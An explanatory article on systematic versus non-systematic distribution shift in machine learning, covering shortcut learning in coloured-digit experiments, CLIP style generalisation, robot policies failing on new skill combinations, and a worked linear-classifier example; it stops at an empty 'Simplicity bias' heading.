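# Systematic and non-systematic distribution shift: why new combinations of known features can be harder for learned models than noise

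## What is the difference between a systematic and a non-systematic shift?

Developers train a machine-learning model on one set of examples, the training data, and evaluate it on separate examples, the test data. The usual theory assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, meaning a source that produces particular kinds of input in particular proportions. This assumption often fails in practice, for example, when a hospital buys a different scanner or a driverless car goes on sale in a country with different weather. Researchers call this distribution shift. After a shift, a model's accuracy can be far below its in-distribution accuracy, which is its accuracy on new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

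In a systematic shift, every feature of the test input appeared in training, but the combination of features is new. In a non-systematic shift, noise alters the input, or the input contains a feature that never appeared in training.

### One grid of digits and colours

Coloured handwritten digits are a common toy example, and a small grid of them is enough to fix the terms. Each image has two properties that vary, called factors: the digit and its colour. One setting of a factor is a value, so red is a value and so is 5. A combination is a joint setting, such as a red 5, and fills one cell of the grid. Suppose the task is to name the digit, the three digits are equally common, and each digit's training images divide among the colours like this:

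| Digit | Red | Green | Blue | Orange | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 0 |

The support of the training distribution is everything that occurs in it, however rarely. Here it includes four of the five colours, all except purple. It also includes six of the fifteen cells, so the coverage (the share of possible combinations that occur in training) is 40%.

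Colour in this grid is a shortcut, meaning an easy feature that predicts the answer in training but does not determine it. A program that ignored shape, answered 3 for red, 5 for green and 8 for blue, and guessed on orange would be right on about 87% of the training images. The images where the shortcut gives the right answer are the majority group, and the orange ones are the minority group.

A green 5 in the test set is in-distribution. A red 5 is a systematic shift, because red and 5 both occurred in training but never together. A purple 5 is an unseen-value shift. A green 5 covered in random pixel static is a noise shift, which does not show up in the grid because the image stays in the same cell as a clean green 5.

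### The formal version

In *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021) write an input as x = C(h_s, h_n), where C is the process that combines semantic factors h_s and non-semantic factors h_n into an image. Semantic factors are the ones people would agree make the object what it is, such as the shape of a digit. Non-semantic factors are things like colour or background. The correct label is y. Colour has no bearing on which digit an image shows, so in unbiased data p(h_n | y) = p(h_n), which means that knowing the digit doesn't help predict the colour. In a biased dataset, this equality doesn't hold.

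Their three main test sets all draw h_s from p(h_s | y), so the digits themselves are ordinary. Only the origin of h_n differs:

- In-distribution: h_n ~ p(h_n | y). Each digit gets its colour by the same scheme as in training.
- Non-systematic shift: h_n ≁ p(h_n). The crossed-out sign means "not drawn from", and a footnote adds that they intend values outside the support.
- Systematic shift: h_n ~ p(h_n | y′), where y′ is a randomly chosen label other than y. Each digit gets a colour that belonged to some other digit.

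The score on each set is the average accuracy, E[1{ŷ(x) = y}], which is the share of images for which the prediction ŷ(x) equals the true label y. A fourth set instead shows an unfamiliar object in familiar colours, and the model should be less confident on these images.

The dataset behind the notation is a larger version of the grid above. Ahmed and colleagues used the digits 1 to 9, reserved 0 for the fourth test set, and gave each digit its own "biasing" colour in 80% of its training images. The other 20% took one of ten further colours. For the systematic test they used only the nine biasing colours and never showed a digit in its own colour. This is slightly harsher than the formula, since sampling from p(h_n | y′) would produce a minority colour about one time in five. They describe the sampling as done "with intent to confuse", which is fair because a program that relied only on the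 biasing colours would score zero.

Their non-systematic test set uses new colours rather than noise. Each new colour is at least 50 units away from every other colour in red-green-blue space, where black and white are about 442 units apart. They also made every pixel of a digit fully on or off before colouring it, so that grey tones would not produce accidental near-matches. In a more photographic dataset, they pasted objects onto scenes. In most training images, boats appeared on beaches and zebras on desert sand, while the non-systematic test put the same objects in front of water towers, waterfalls and zen gardens. Models trained in the ordinary way did worse on the systematic set than on the non-systematic one. This result compares re-paired backgrounds with unfamiliar backgrounds, though it is easily misread as a comparison with noise.

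### Noise and unseen values

In ordinary speech, "non-systematic" describes random noise at least as well as it describes a new colour, so the two kinds of shift need separate names. A noise shift adds random disturbance unrelated to the correct answer, such as pixel noise in an image or typing errors in a sentence. An unseen-value shift gives some factor, such as colour, a value that never occurred in training.

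The difference affects how hard a test can get. A purple 5 has the same shape as a green one, so the image still contains all the evidence needed to identify the digit. Static obscures the shape, and with enough of it, no person or model could identify the digit. Any comparison between noise and another kind of shift therefore depends on how much noise the experimenter adds.

The line between systematic and non-systematic shifts depends partly on how one describes the process that generates the data. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) assume that training and test images come from the same generator, and that a shift changes only how often the generator receives each combination of factor values. They define an unseen data shift as one in which a factor value has probability zero in training and more than zero in the test. They also require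 training to include more than one other value of that factor. A model trained only on green digits has had no chance to learn that colour is irrelevant, so we would learn little from its failure on purple ones. Pixel static has no obvious place in this scheme, because it changes the generator.

Noise can also be a factor in a systematic shift. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* that benchmark designers can treat a transformation, including a corruption such as altered brightness, as an attribute and match it to labels. If most 3s in training were grainy and most 5s were clean, a model could use graininess as a shortcut to tell them apart, and a grainy 5 in the test would be a systematic shift. A disturbance is non-systematic when it is unrelated to the correct label in both training and test.

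A single image can also contain both kinds of shift. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, the training squares are all red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue, and the backgrounds are all orange or green. The test set samples each attribute uniformly, so it also includes purple backgrounds. A blue square on a purple background has both a new pairing of shape and color and a new background color, so a model's error on it can't be attributed to either one alone.

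Wiles and colleagues also use an even-handed test set. If each shape had its own colour in training, a grid of three shapes by three colours has three familiar cells out of nine, so a program that relied on colour alone would score a third. The same program would score zero on a test set like that of Ahmed and colleagues, which excludes each digit's own colour. The two designs test the same weakness, but their raw accuracies are not comparable.

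### Misleading combinations and missing combinations

A red 5 in the grid above is difficult because its cell was empty in training and because red had always appeared with 3. A combination is missing if it never occurred in training, and misleading if one of its values went with a different answer in training. A combination can be either one without being the other.

A larger grid, with ten digits and ten colours, can leave out some combinations while making colour almost useless as a clue to the digit. Each digit appears equally often in nine of the colours and never in the tenth, and the missing colour is different for each digit. The training data then covers 90% of the combinations. Each colour rules out only one digit, so a program that used colour alone would be right one time in nine, compared with one in ten by guessing. If a model trained on this grid fails on the ten missing combinations,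 a strong shortcut is not a good explanation.

In a second version of their training set, Ahmed and colleagues coloured the minority group with the biasing colours of other digits, so red 5s occurred in training, though rarely. The systematic test set stayed the same. Its combinations could still mislead a model, because most red digits in training were 3s. A systematic shift in the full sense therefore covers both combinations that are absent from training and combinations that occur there in different proportions.

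*On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) defines systematic shift in terms of labels. Each label y is a list of factor values, all of which the model has to predict. No test label y occurs in training, but for every factor i, some training label y′ has y′_i = y_i. Each test label is therefore a new combination of values that were seen in training. Li's experiments merge items from two ten-class datasets, such as a picture of clothing and a picture of a digit. Training pairs each class from the first dataset with five classes from the second, and the test pairs it with the other five, so training covers 50 of the 100 possible combinations. In training, knowing the class of one item narrows down the class of the other without fully determining it.

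Missing combinations are almost unavoidable in real data. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) calculates that covering every combination of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, would take more than a trillion images. Its base case of "compositional shift" is a two-by-two grid of gender and hair colour with only blond women missing.

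In that example, leaving blond women out of training also creates a misleading correlation. Every blond person in training is then a man, so a model that predicts gender can learn that blond hair means "man", which is wrong for every blond woman in the test data. One empty cell in a two-by-two grid always creates such a correlation. Missing combinations can be cleanly separated from misleading correlations only when each factor has many values and the gaps are spread out, so claims that combinations are "merely missing" need to be checked against the size of the grid.

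Training correlations can also be misleading to different degrees. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) describes two modes of the image benchmark Spawrious. In the one-to-one mode, each class has exactly one attribute in training, and the test uses new pairings. In the many-to-many mode, a group of classes is paired with a group of attributes in training, so an attribute indicates several classes instead of one. The test then changes which groups are paired.

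### Where the word comes from

The term "systematic" comes from a debate in cognitive science. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining thought by networks of simple neuron-like units. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) restate their argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A symbolic system explains this by default, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts, a relation and its terms. A network that can represent the first sentence might not be able to represent the second, because it need not represent John, Mary and seeing as separate parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism could at best describe how a symbolic mind is implemented.

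Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned systematicity into something to measure in machine learning. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice", and they tested whether recurrent neural networks could do the same with simple navigation commands. This was a slightly different question from Fodor and Pylyshyn's, who wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that good behaviour does not supply that explanation, since a lookup table with all four sentences of a tiny language behaves perfectly without explaining anything. Ahmed and colleagues narrowed the term further. They acknowledge that the older usage includes recombining meaningful parts with each other, but they consider only recombinations of an object with a colour or background, so passing their test does not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's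 1988 challenge.

Outside this line of work, "systematic" can mean nearly the reverse. In measurement, a systematic error comes from a consistent fault in the apparatus rather than from chance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, use the word that way for the small pixel differences that arise when a deployed system decodes or resizes images with different software than its developers used in training. Those differences lowered their classifiers' accuracy by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. They create no new combinations of features, so in the terms above they are a non-systematic shift. Statisticians also use the word in a sense that doesn't involve new combinations. For Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, a systematic shift is a stable difference between populations, such as a hospital that specialises in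 older patients, and the non-systematic part is the remaining random variation between sites.

### Covariate shift, diversity and correlation

Covariate shift, the most common textbook category, includes both systematic and non-systematic shifts. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given the input stays the same. For example, a 5 is still a 5 whether it is red or purple. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts changes in contrast and brightness as covariate shift, and Li includes missing combinations too. A misleading combination does change the distribution of labels given the colour alone, but this only hurts a model that relies on colour.

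Support matters because the standard remedy for covariate shift, reweighting, depends on it. Reweighting counts each training example in proportion to how much more common its type is in the test data than in the training data, p_test divided by p_train. If the training data contain no red 5s, p_train is zero for that combination and there are no examples to reweight. Reweighting can still help if red 5s are present but rare.

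Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, draw a line much closer to the one between systematic and non-systematic shift. They take the labelling rule as fixed and look at features z that do not determine the label. With p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, they split these features into a set S, where p(z)·q(z) = 0, and a set T, where both are above zero. Two quantities follow, each between 0 and 1:

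- Diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz
- Correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Diversity shift measures how much of the data has features that appear in only one of the two distributions. Correlation shift measures how much the relationship between shared features and labels differs between the distributions. It weights each feature by the square root of the product of its two probability densities, so features that are rare in either distribution count for little.

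Both shifts can be calculated for the three-digit grid by replacing the integrals with sums over colours. If every test digit is purple, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. If each test digit instead takes the other two digits' colours (from red, green and blue) in equal shares, correlation shift is about 0.89, and diversity shift is 0.1 because orange no longer appears. Unseen values therefore count as diversity shift, while misleading combinations count as correlation shift. Noise of a kind not seen in training would also count as diversity shift.

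The distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift fits missing combinations less well. In the ten-by-ten grid, with the ten absent cells as the test set, every colour is equally common in training and test, so diversity shift is 0. Each colour appears with nine digits in training and only with the tenth in the test, so correlation shift is 1, the maximum. This is higher than in the grid where colour was a strong shortcut, even though a model had almost nothing to gain from using colour here. The measure reflects the change in pairing, so a high-scoring dataset may contain misleading combinations or only missing ones.

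## Which shift did more damage when both were tested on the same models?

In the founding experiment, new combinations did more damage than unseen values on all three datasets. Later results from image-text models and robots are mostly similar, but the size of the gap varies a lot, and sometimes unseen values do more damage. Very few of these studies used random noise, so most of the evidence comes from comparing new combinations with unseen values.

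### Digits, objects and backgrounds

Ahmed and colleagues ran the comparison on three datasets: the coloured digits, the nine kinds of object pasted onto scenes, and the same objects on flat colours. All three had the 80/20 split between majority and minority groups.

They then trained image-recognition networks in the ordinary way, which means minimising the average error on the training images, and repeated every experiment five times. These were the average accuracies:

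| Dataset | In-distribution | Unseen colours or scenes | Recombined colours or scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in colours | 99.6% | 53.3% | 38.7% |
| Objects on colours | 90.6% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
| Objects on scenes | 81.1% | 45.3% | 29.2% |

Recombination reduced performance by an extra 15, 26 and 16 percentage points. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 5 points for objects on unseen colours and at most a little over 2 points elsewhere.

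The 1.1% is the most informative number in the table because it is so far below chance. Guessing among the nine classes would get about 100 of the 900 test images right, and this network got about ten. To do that much worse than guessing, it must have relied on something that consistently indicated a wrong class, and only the background did that. Every test object stood on another class's colour, so a program that used the background alone would have scored zero.

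The network could still recognise many of the objects. In the in-distribution test, 80% of the images had the expected colour. Even if the network got all of those right, it must have got at least 53% of the rest right to reach 90.6% overall. The same calculation gives at least 98% for the digits. So the digit network could read almost any digit in a familiar colour that carried no information, but only 39% of digits in a colour that had belonged to another digit.

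Objects on flat colours were the most extreme test because the backgrounds were much simpler than the objects. A network can learn a plain green background far more easily than the shape of a dog in an image 64 pixels wide. Scenes are more complicated than flat colours, which may be why accuracy on recombined scenes stayed well above chance.

Unseen colours also did a lot of damage, but misleading pairings may have caused some of it. The new colours only had to differ slightly from the old ones, so some probably still resembled an old colour. A network that had learned "red means 3" might well apply that rule to a reddish orange. If so, the "unseen" column includes damage from both causes, and the table understates the difference between the two kinds of shift.

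### The same experiment with the order reversed

Which shift did more damage depends on what the minority group looks like. The digit results above come from the training set whose minority images had ten extra colours. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the experiment with their second version of the training set, in which the minority images had the colours of other digits.

With this change, accuracy on recombined colours rose from 38.7% to 97.6%. Accuracy on unseen colours rose too, from 53.3% to 85.1%, but it was now the lower of the two. In-distribution accuracy fell by about one point, to 98.7%.

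The shortcut of naming each digit by its usual colour would have been right on 80% of the training images in both versions. In the original version, the images outside the majority group had colours of their own, so the rule "red means 3" never produced an error. In the new version, the rule did produce errors, and training corrected the network each time.

The new version had far more pairings of its nine colours with digits, which seems to have taught the network to rely less on colour in general. That would explain why the network also did better on colours it had never seen. More variety in colour can't explain the improvement, because the old version had nineteen colours.

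The recombined test set became easier in another sense as well, because its combinations were no longer missing from training altogether. The reversal therefore shows that a fairly small number of counterexamples can remove most of the damage from a misleading pairing. It doesn't show that a network trained this way could handle a pairing it had never seen. (Most of the paper is about training methods that discourage reliance on the background, and several of these also raised accuracy on recombined images.)

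### CLIP and sketches

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) kept the test images the same and changed the training data, so the results could not differ because one test set had harder images than another. CLIP learns from captioned images to match pictures with text. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a caption for each possible class and choosing the best match.

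The two factors here are object class and visual style. Suppose CLIP is tested on sketches of dogs. If its training data included no sketches, then "sketch" is an unseen value of visual style. If the data included photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats, then a sketch of a dog is a new combination of familiar values.

Kempf and colleagues started with a large set of captioned images, nearly all photographs, that covered every class. They added different mixtures of clipart, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches, and kept the total amount of training data about the same. The table gives accuracy on the same sketches each time, averaged so that every class counts equally:

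| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs, plus sketches of some other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs and other styles, plus sketches of some other classes | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches only of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

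Seeing sketches or clipart of some objects, such as cats, did not help CLIP recognize other objects, such as dogs, in the same style. For sketches, accuracy was 2 points lower than when CLIP had seen no sketches at all. That difference is small, and it did not appear for clipart, where the two scores were 27.4% and 27.6%.

Kempf and colleagues propose another shortcut as the explanation. If the training sketches show only a limited set of classes, CLIP may learn that any sketch must belong to one of them. This pushes it towards wrong answers, because the test sketches all show other classes. They tested this by swapping in training sketches of things that were not on the list of possible answers. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like, but associating sketches with those things could no longer lead it to a wrong answer on the list. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points, to 36.9%. The same swap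 raised accuracy by 7.9 points when the rest of the training data was only photographs.

The new sketches came from a different collection, which may explain some of the gain. Still, the result fits well with the digit experiment. A new combination of class and style was slightly harder than an unseen style when the familiar sketches suggested competing answers, and clearly easier when they didn't.

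The variety of styles in training mattered more than either of these differences. Adding images in other styles, but no sketches, to the training photographs raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. Kempf and colleagues found consistent patterns with two other collections of captioned images and with other types of image encoder. But CLIP failed on their doodle test even after training on all the other styles.

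### Blurred cameras and replaced targets

Robot experiments come closer to a comparison with noise. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Once trained, it is often called a policy. Many policies succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on altered versions of these tasks. Its "sensor noise" consists of motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog and distortion like that from textured glass. These all degrade the image in ways unrelated to the task, so they fit the definition of a noise shift reasonably well, though none is random pixel static. With this noise, the success rate of one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 76.7%.

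The researchers also changed the goal. For example, in a scene where the robot had learned to pick up a can of alphabet soup, they told it to pick up the tomato sauce nearby. The success rate fell almost to zero. The robots usually moved competently but carried out the old task. In one case, the researchers asked for butter and the robot picked up the soup.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report results from a very similar test in *When Vision Overrides Language*. When they named a different object in the scene, OpenVLA-OFT never completed the new task and completed the original one 97.6% of the time. A newer policy, π0.5, completed the new task in 5.8% of attempts and the original in 66.8%.

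On these figures, recombination seems to do far more damage than blur. But a replaced target is a new combination of familiar parts only if the robot has learned to pick up the new object in some other scene. Fei and colleagues describe the new targets as "OOD objects" (out of distribution), yet at least some of them were familiar. Butter, for example, is the new target in one of their examples and the original target in another.

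Position is a bigger problem. In LIBERO, each object starts within a region only a few centimetres wide, so in a given scene the arm always reached for almost the same spot during training. A new target is somewhere else, perhaps where the robot has never picked anything up. Fei and colleagues found that just moving the original target also caused a large drop in success. Some of the replaced-target tasks therefore probably combine a new pairing with an unseen position.

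These policies may also never have learned to use the instruction. When Fang and colleagues removed it, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO's object-picking tasks fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%. The scene was enough to identify the task. This is in effect the coloured-digit experiment with no minority group, because the shortcut was right in every training example.

*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used another set of simulated tasks, suggests that a policy can ignore the instruction even when nothing about the scene is new. In one training task, robots sort blocks by size, starting with the smallest. Ten policies moved the smallest block first in 193 of 200 runs with the usual instruction, 182 of 200 when the instruction asked for the largest block, and 164 of 200 with no instruction. Each training task had a single fixed goal, so the policies had never needed to tell the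 blocks apart by name.

In new scenes, Li and colleagues gave each policy the same starting position several times and named a different object each time. The ten policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 cases, while choosing an object at random would have succeeded in 16%. A policy that always picks the same object does worse than random choice because it fails at least one instruction in every case. An agent built on GPT-6, OpenAI's general-purpose model, succeeded in 88% of the cases it attempted, so the instructions were clear enough and the tasks were possible.

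Some policies do better than this. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that π0.5 could use a new description to find a different object in an unchanged scene. In the tests by Li and colleagues, two policies often followed the colour named in the instruction. π0.5 followed all three colour instructions in six of ten cases, and LingBot-VA did so in all ten. Both had the same training demonstrations as the other policies, so the data alone didn't make the others fail.

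Target replacement is good evidence that many robot policies follow the scene when it conflicts with the instruction. It is weaker evidence about recombination in general, because the policies may never have learned one of the two things they were supposed to combine.

Other changes besides recombination could also reduce success to almost nothing. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, moving the camera took a policy called UniVLA from 95.2% to 4.3%, and changing the arm's starting pose took π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, from 94.2% to 6.6%. These are mostly unseen-value shifts. The effect of noise also varied widely between policies: it lowered success by 10 percentage points for one and 70 for another.

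### Robots asked for new combinations of skills

A fairer test of recombination would use a single scene for all the training tasks, so that the robot needs the instruction to determine the task. LIBERO-Goal, one group of LIBERO tasks, does this. Fang and colleagues found that without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 each succeeded on only about 10% of these tasks.

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) used LIBERO-Goal to test whether publicly available policies could recombine skills. The training demonstrations include putting a wine bottle on a rack and a bowl on a stove, but never the wine bottle on the stove. The researchers chose five combinations of this kind, leaving out any that seemed physically awkward, and worded the new instructions with exact phrases from the training instructions. The scene and the starting positions stayed the same.

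| Policy | Six demonstrated combinations | Five new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% |

This is stronger evidence than the results with replaced targets, because the policies did use instructions and had already picked up each object and placed something at each destination. They still failed at most of the new combinations, although π0.5 succeeded about half the time.

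In many of the failures, the model got either the object or the destination right. When Yang and colleagues asked π0.5 to put the wine bottle on the stove, it put the bottle on the rack. Across the five new tasks, π0.5 completed an old task with the correct object but the wrong destination in 38% of attempts. π0 more often made the opposite error, completing an old task with the correct destination but the wrong object in 49% of its attempts.

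Yang and colleagues also built a simpler test with four cubes and four plates in matching colours. They trained the policies on only the 4 same-colour pairs, such as the red cube and the red plate, out of 16 possible pairs. After standard training of the full model, π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.7 succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on these pairs, but only 8.4%, 2.8% and 1.1% of the time, respectively, on the other 12. When the task included a third step, pressing a coloured button, the success rate on new combinations was at most 1.1%.

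These low success rates, if anything, slightly overstate how well the policies handle new combinations, because Yang and colleagues saved several versions of each policy during training and reported the one that did best on those combinations. However, the training data was about as misleading as it could be, because the cube's colour perfectly predicted the plate's colour and each cube started in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate. The size of the failure also depends on how the model is adapted. A lighter form of training, which adjusts only a small part of the language and vision component, raised π0.5's success on new pairs to 46.3%.

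The problem also occurred outside simulation, on a real robot arm, where π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at same-colour pairs and 9 of 60 attempts at new pairs. A modified training method raised success on the new pairs to 43 of 60 without adding demonstrations of them.

Recombination can fail even when the training pairs are less strongly correlated. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested SmolVLA, a small robot policy, with five objects and five regions of a table. Each object appeared in three of the regions during training and in the other two during testing. Training covered 60% of the possible pairs and included every object and every region. Success fell from 44% on familiar pairs to 0% on new ones. The arm came within 5 centimetres of the correct object in 100% of the familiar cases and 2% of the new ones.

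The arm still grasped some object in 31% of the new cases, compared with 57% of the familiar ones. It had kept part of its grasping skill but was going to the wrong place. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) reports that other robot policies also tend to keep their local manipulation skills under new combinations but choose the wrong place to act.

New combinations may not fully explain SmolVLA's failure. When Emukpere and colleagues let any object appear anywhere on the table in both training and testing, success was only 2%, and 100,000 demonstrations made no real difference. The policy seems to have been bad at finding a named object by sight and to have relied on memorized locations whenever it could. A policy with that weakness will fail on new pairings and on many other tasks.

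### Mixing the training tasks

As with the digits, the robots' failure can largely disappear when the training data mixes the factors. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to pick up one of four objects, put it in one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks.

In one experiment, the policy was trained on four tasks, in which each object always went with the same container and the same button. It learned these tasks well but almost always failed on the other 60. In another, it was trained on 16 tasks chosen so that every pair of values (each object with each container, each object with each button, and each container with each button) occurred exactly once. Success on the remaining 48 tasks was 78.2%. Training on all 64 tasks with the same total number of demonstrations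 gave 78.6%, so leaving out the other combinations barely reduced success.

In the set of 16 tasks, no single factor predicts another; the object, for example, doesn't predict the container. This removes the simple shortcuts. The policy also sees examples of every pair of values it will later encounter, so only the triples are new. This test is therefore milder than the one with the coloured cubes, where the pairs themselves were new.

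Wang and colleagues also checked whether the policy trained on four tasks lacked the necessary skills or was failing to choose between them. They trained it further on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and its success rate outside the original four rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A new policy trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. The first policy had evidently learned useful skills from its four tasks, since so few examples were enough to redirect them. But the extra training included the other 60 tasks, so the 54.7% doesn't measure performance on unseen combinations. The result is more like that of the reversed digit experiment, where rare examples of the awkward pairings were enough to change the network's behavior.

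### Random noise and recombination on one model

Studies that test the same trained models on both random noise and new combinations are hard to find. Some seemingly relevant studies add noise during training instead. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted random tokens, the units of text a language model reads, into the training data. Accuracy on new combinations fell from about 47% with no inserted tokens to 42% with fifteen. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that its main findings about recombination held up when two labels were changed at random in 10% of the training images. Both experiments measure how well models handle new combinations after noisy training, not how well they handle noisy test inputs.

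The robot studies allow a rough comparison of the two shifts on two policies, π0 and π0-FAST. Fei and colleagues measured the effect of blur, fog and distortion on these policies, and Yang and colleagues measured the effect of new skill combinations on publicly released versions of them.

| Policy | Success without and with noise | Success on demonstrated and new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% → 79.4% | 94.6% → 2.9% |
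| π0-FAST | 85.5% → 75.8% | 88.8% → 19.5% |

New combinations lowered π0's success rate by about 92 percentage points, and noise lowered it by about 15. For π0-FAST, the drops were 69 and 10 points. Small mismatches between the studies are unlikely to explain differences this large, but the two teams used different tasks and may not have used identical versions of the policies. The noise figures are averages over all four groups of LIBERO tasks and various noise strengths, and stronger noise would have reduced success further. The recombination figures cover only five tasks from one group, so a single task can change the average considerably. π0-FAST succeeded in 88% of its attempts to put the cream cheese on the plate, but in only about 2% of its attempts at the other four tasks.

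## Why can a new combination reverse an answer that noise only weakens?

If a model has only lost information, its accuracy should fall towards chance but not below it. The object network scored 1.1% on recombined flat backgrounds, far below chance, because it had learned to rely on the background during ordinary training.

### How training comes to rely on a shortcut

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error averaged over the training examples. The usual loss functions penalise a confident wrong answer heavily and a confident right answer very little. An example therefore influences the weights mainly while the network gets it wrong or is unsure about it.

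In the grid of three digits, colour alone determines the answer in 80% of the images. Learning to detect red takes much less adjustment of the weights than learning to recognise the shape of a 3, so the network soon gets most of these images right by colour. Their loss is then close to zero, so they have little further effect on the weights. They still contain good evidence about shape, but learning to use it would barely reduce the loss.

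That leaves the orange images, a fifth of the data, for the network to learn shape from. None of them contradicts the rule that red means 3, so the network can learn to read orange digits and still keep the rule. Researchers call this gradient starvation. The gradient sets the size and direction of each training step, and it depends on the network's remaining error. When the network reduces that error by using a dominant feature, little gradient is left for learning the others.

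### A worked example with two features

A small example shows what each kind of shift does to a classifier that has learned a shortcut. The classifier separates two classes, +1 and −1, using two measurements, shape and colour. Shape averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, while colour averages +2 and −2. Within each class, the measurements are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Colour is the better clue, since it would give 97.7% accuracy by itself and shape would give 84.1%.

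A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total. When the measurements vary independently, the best weight for each is proportional to its class average divided by its variance, which gives weights of (1, 2):

score = shape + 2 × colour

For an example from class +1, the average score is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and the standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24. The classifier is right when the score is above zero, and the average is 5 / √5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations above zero. Accuracy is therefore Φ(2.24) ≈ 98.7%, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its centre. By symmetry, accuracy is the same for class −1.

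| Test condition | Average score for class +1 | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5 | 2.24 | Φ(2.24) = 98.7% |
| Noise that doubles each standard deviation | 5 | 4.47 | Φ(1.12) = 86.8% |
| A new colour, neutral between the classes | 1 | 2.24 | Φ(0.45) = 67.3% |
| The other class's colour | −3 | 2.24 | Φ(−1.34) = 9.0% |

Noise leaves the average score at 5 but spreads the scores out, so more of them fall on the wrong side of zero. The margin, which is the average score's distance from zero in standard deviations, shrinks but stays positive. Noise would have to multiply the standard deviation by five to lower accuracy as much as the neutral colour does, and no amount of noise would bring accuracy below 50%.

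When an example has the other class's colour, shape still contributes +1 on average, but colour now contributes −4. The total changes sign, and the classifier gets 91% of the examples wrong. The evidence from shape is unchanged and would still give 84.1% accuracy if the classifier used it alone.

Suppose instead that colour was unrelated to class in training, because half the examples of each class had colours around +2 and half around −2. The best weights are then (1, 0). In-distribution accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%, and swapping the colours doesn't change it, because colour has zero weight. The same noise as before lowers accuracy to Φ(0.5) = 69.1%, a loss of 15 points compared with 12 for the first classifier, so noise is now the harder test.

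The second classifier is also 15 points less accurate on ordinary data. Colour carried real information in the first classifier's training set, so using colour improved its accuracy on that data. Someone who looked only at in-distribution accuracy would prefer the first classifier.

Most training sets lie between these two extremes. If 20% of the training examples are counterexamples, with the other class's colour, fitting the weights by least squares gives colour a weight of about 0.34, against 1 for shape. Accuracy on swapped colours is then only about 62%, but still above chance. The average score on swapped colours changes sign only if fewer than about 14% of the training examples are counterexamples. The digit experiment showed the same trend, with rare counterexamples removing most of the damage.

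The example omits some effects that noise can have on a real network. In a linear model, noise that averages to zero can't change the average score, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. But most image networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. If such a unit's input is normally zero, zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ raises its average output to about 0.4σ. Pixel values also have limits, so noise can only make a black pixel brighter. Fog and blur don't average to zero in the first place. Noise can therefore push a network's answers towards one class, and accuracy on the other classes may fall below chance.

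The example also gives the classifier its two features directly, whereas a network has to compute shape from pixels. Static may destroy a digit's outline long before it hides the colour.

### Simplicity bias

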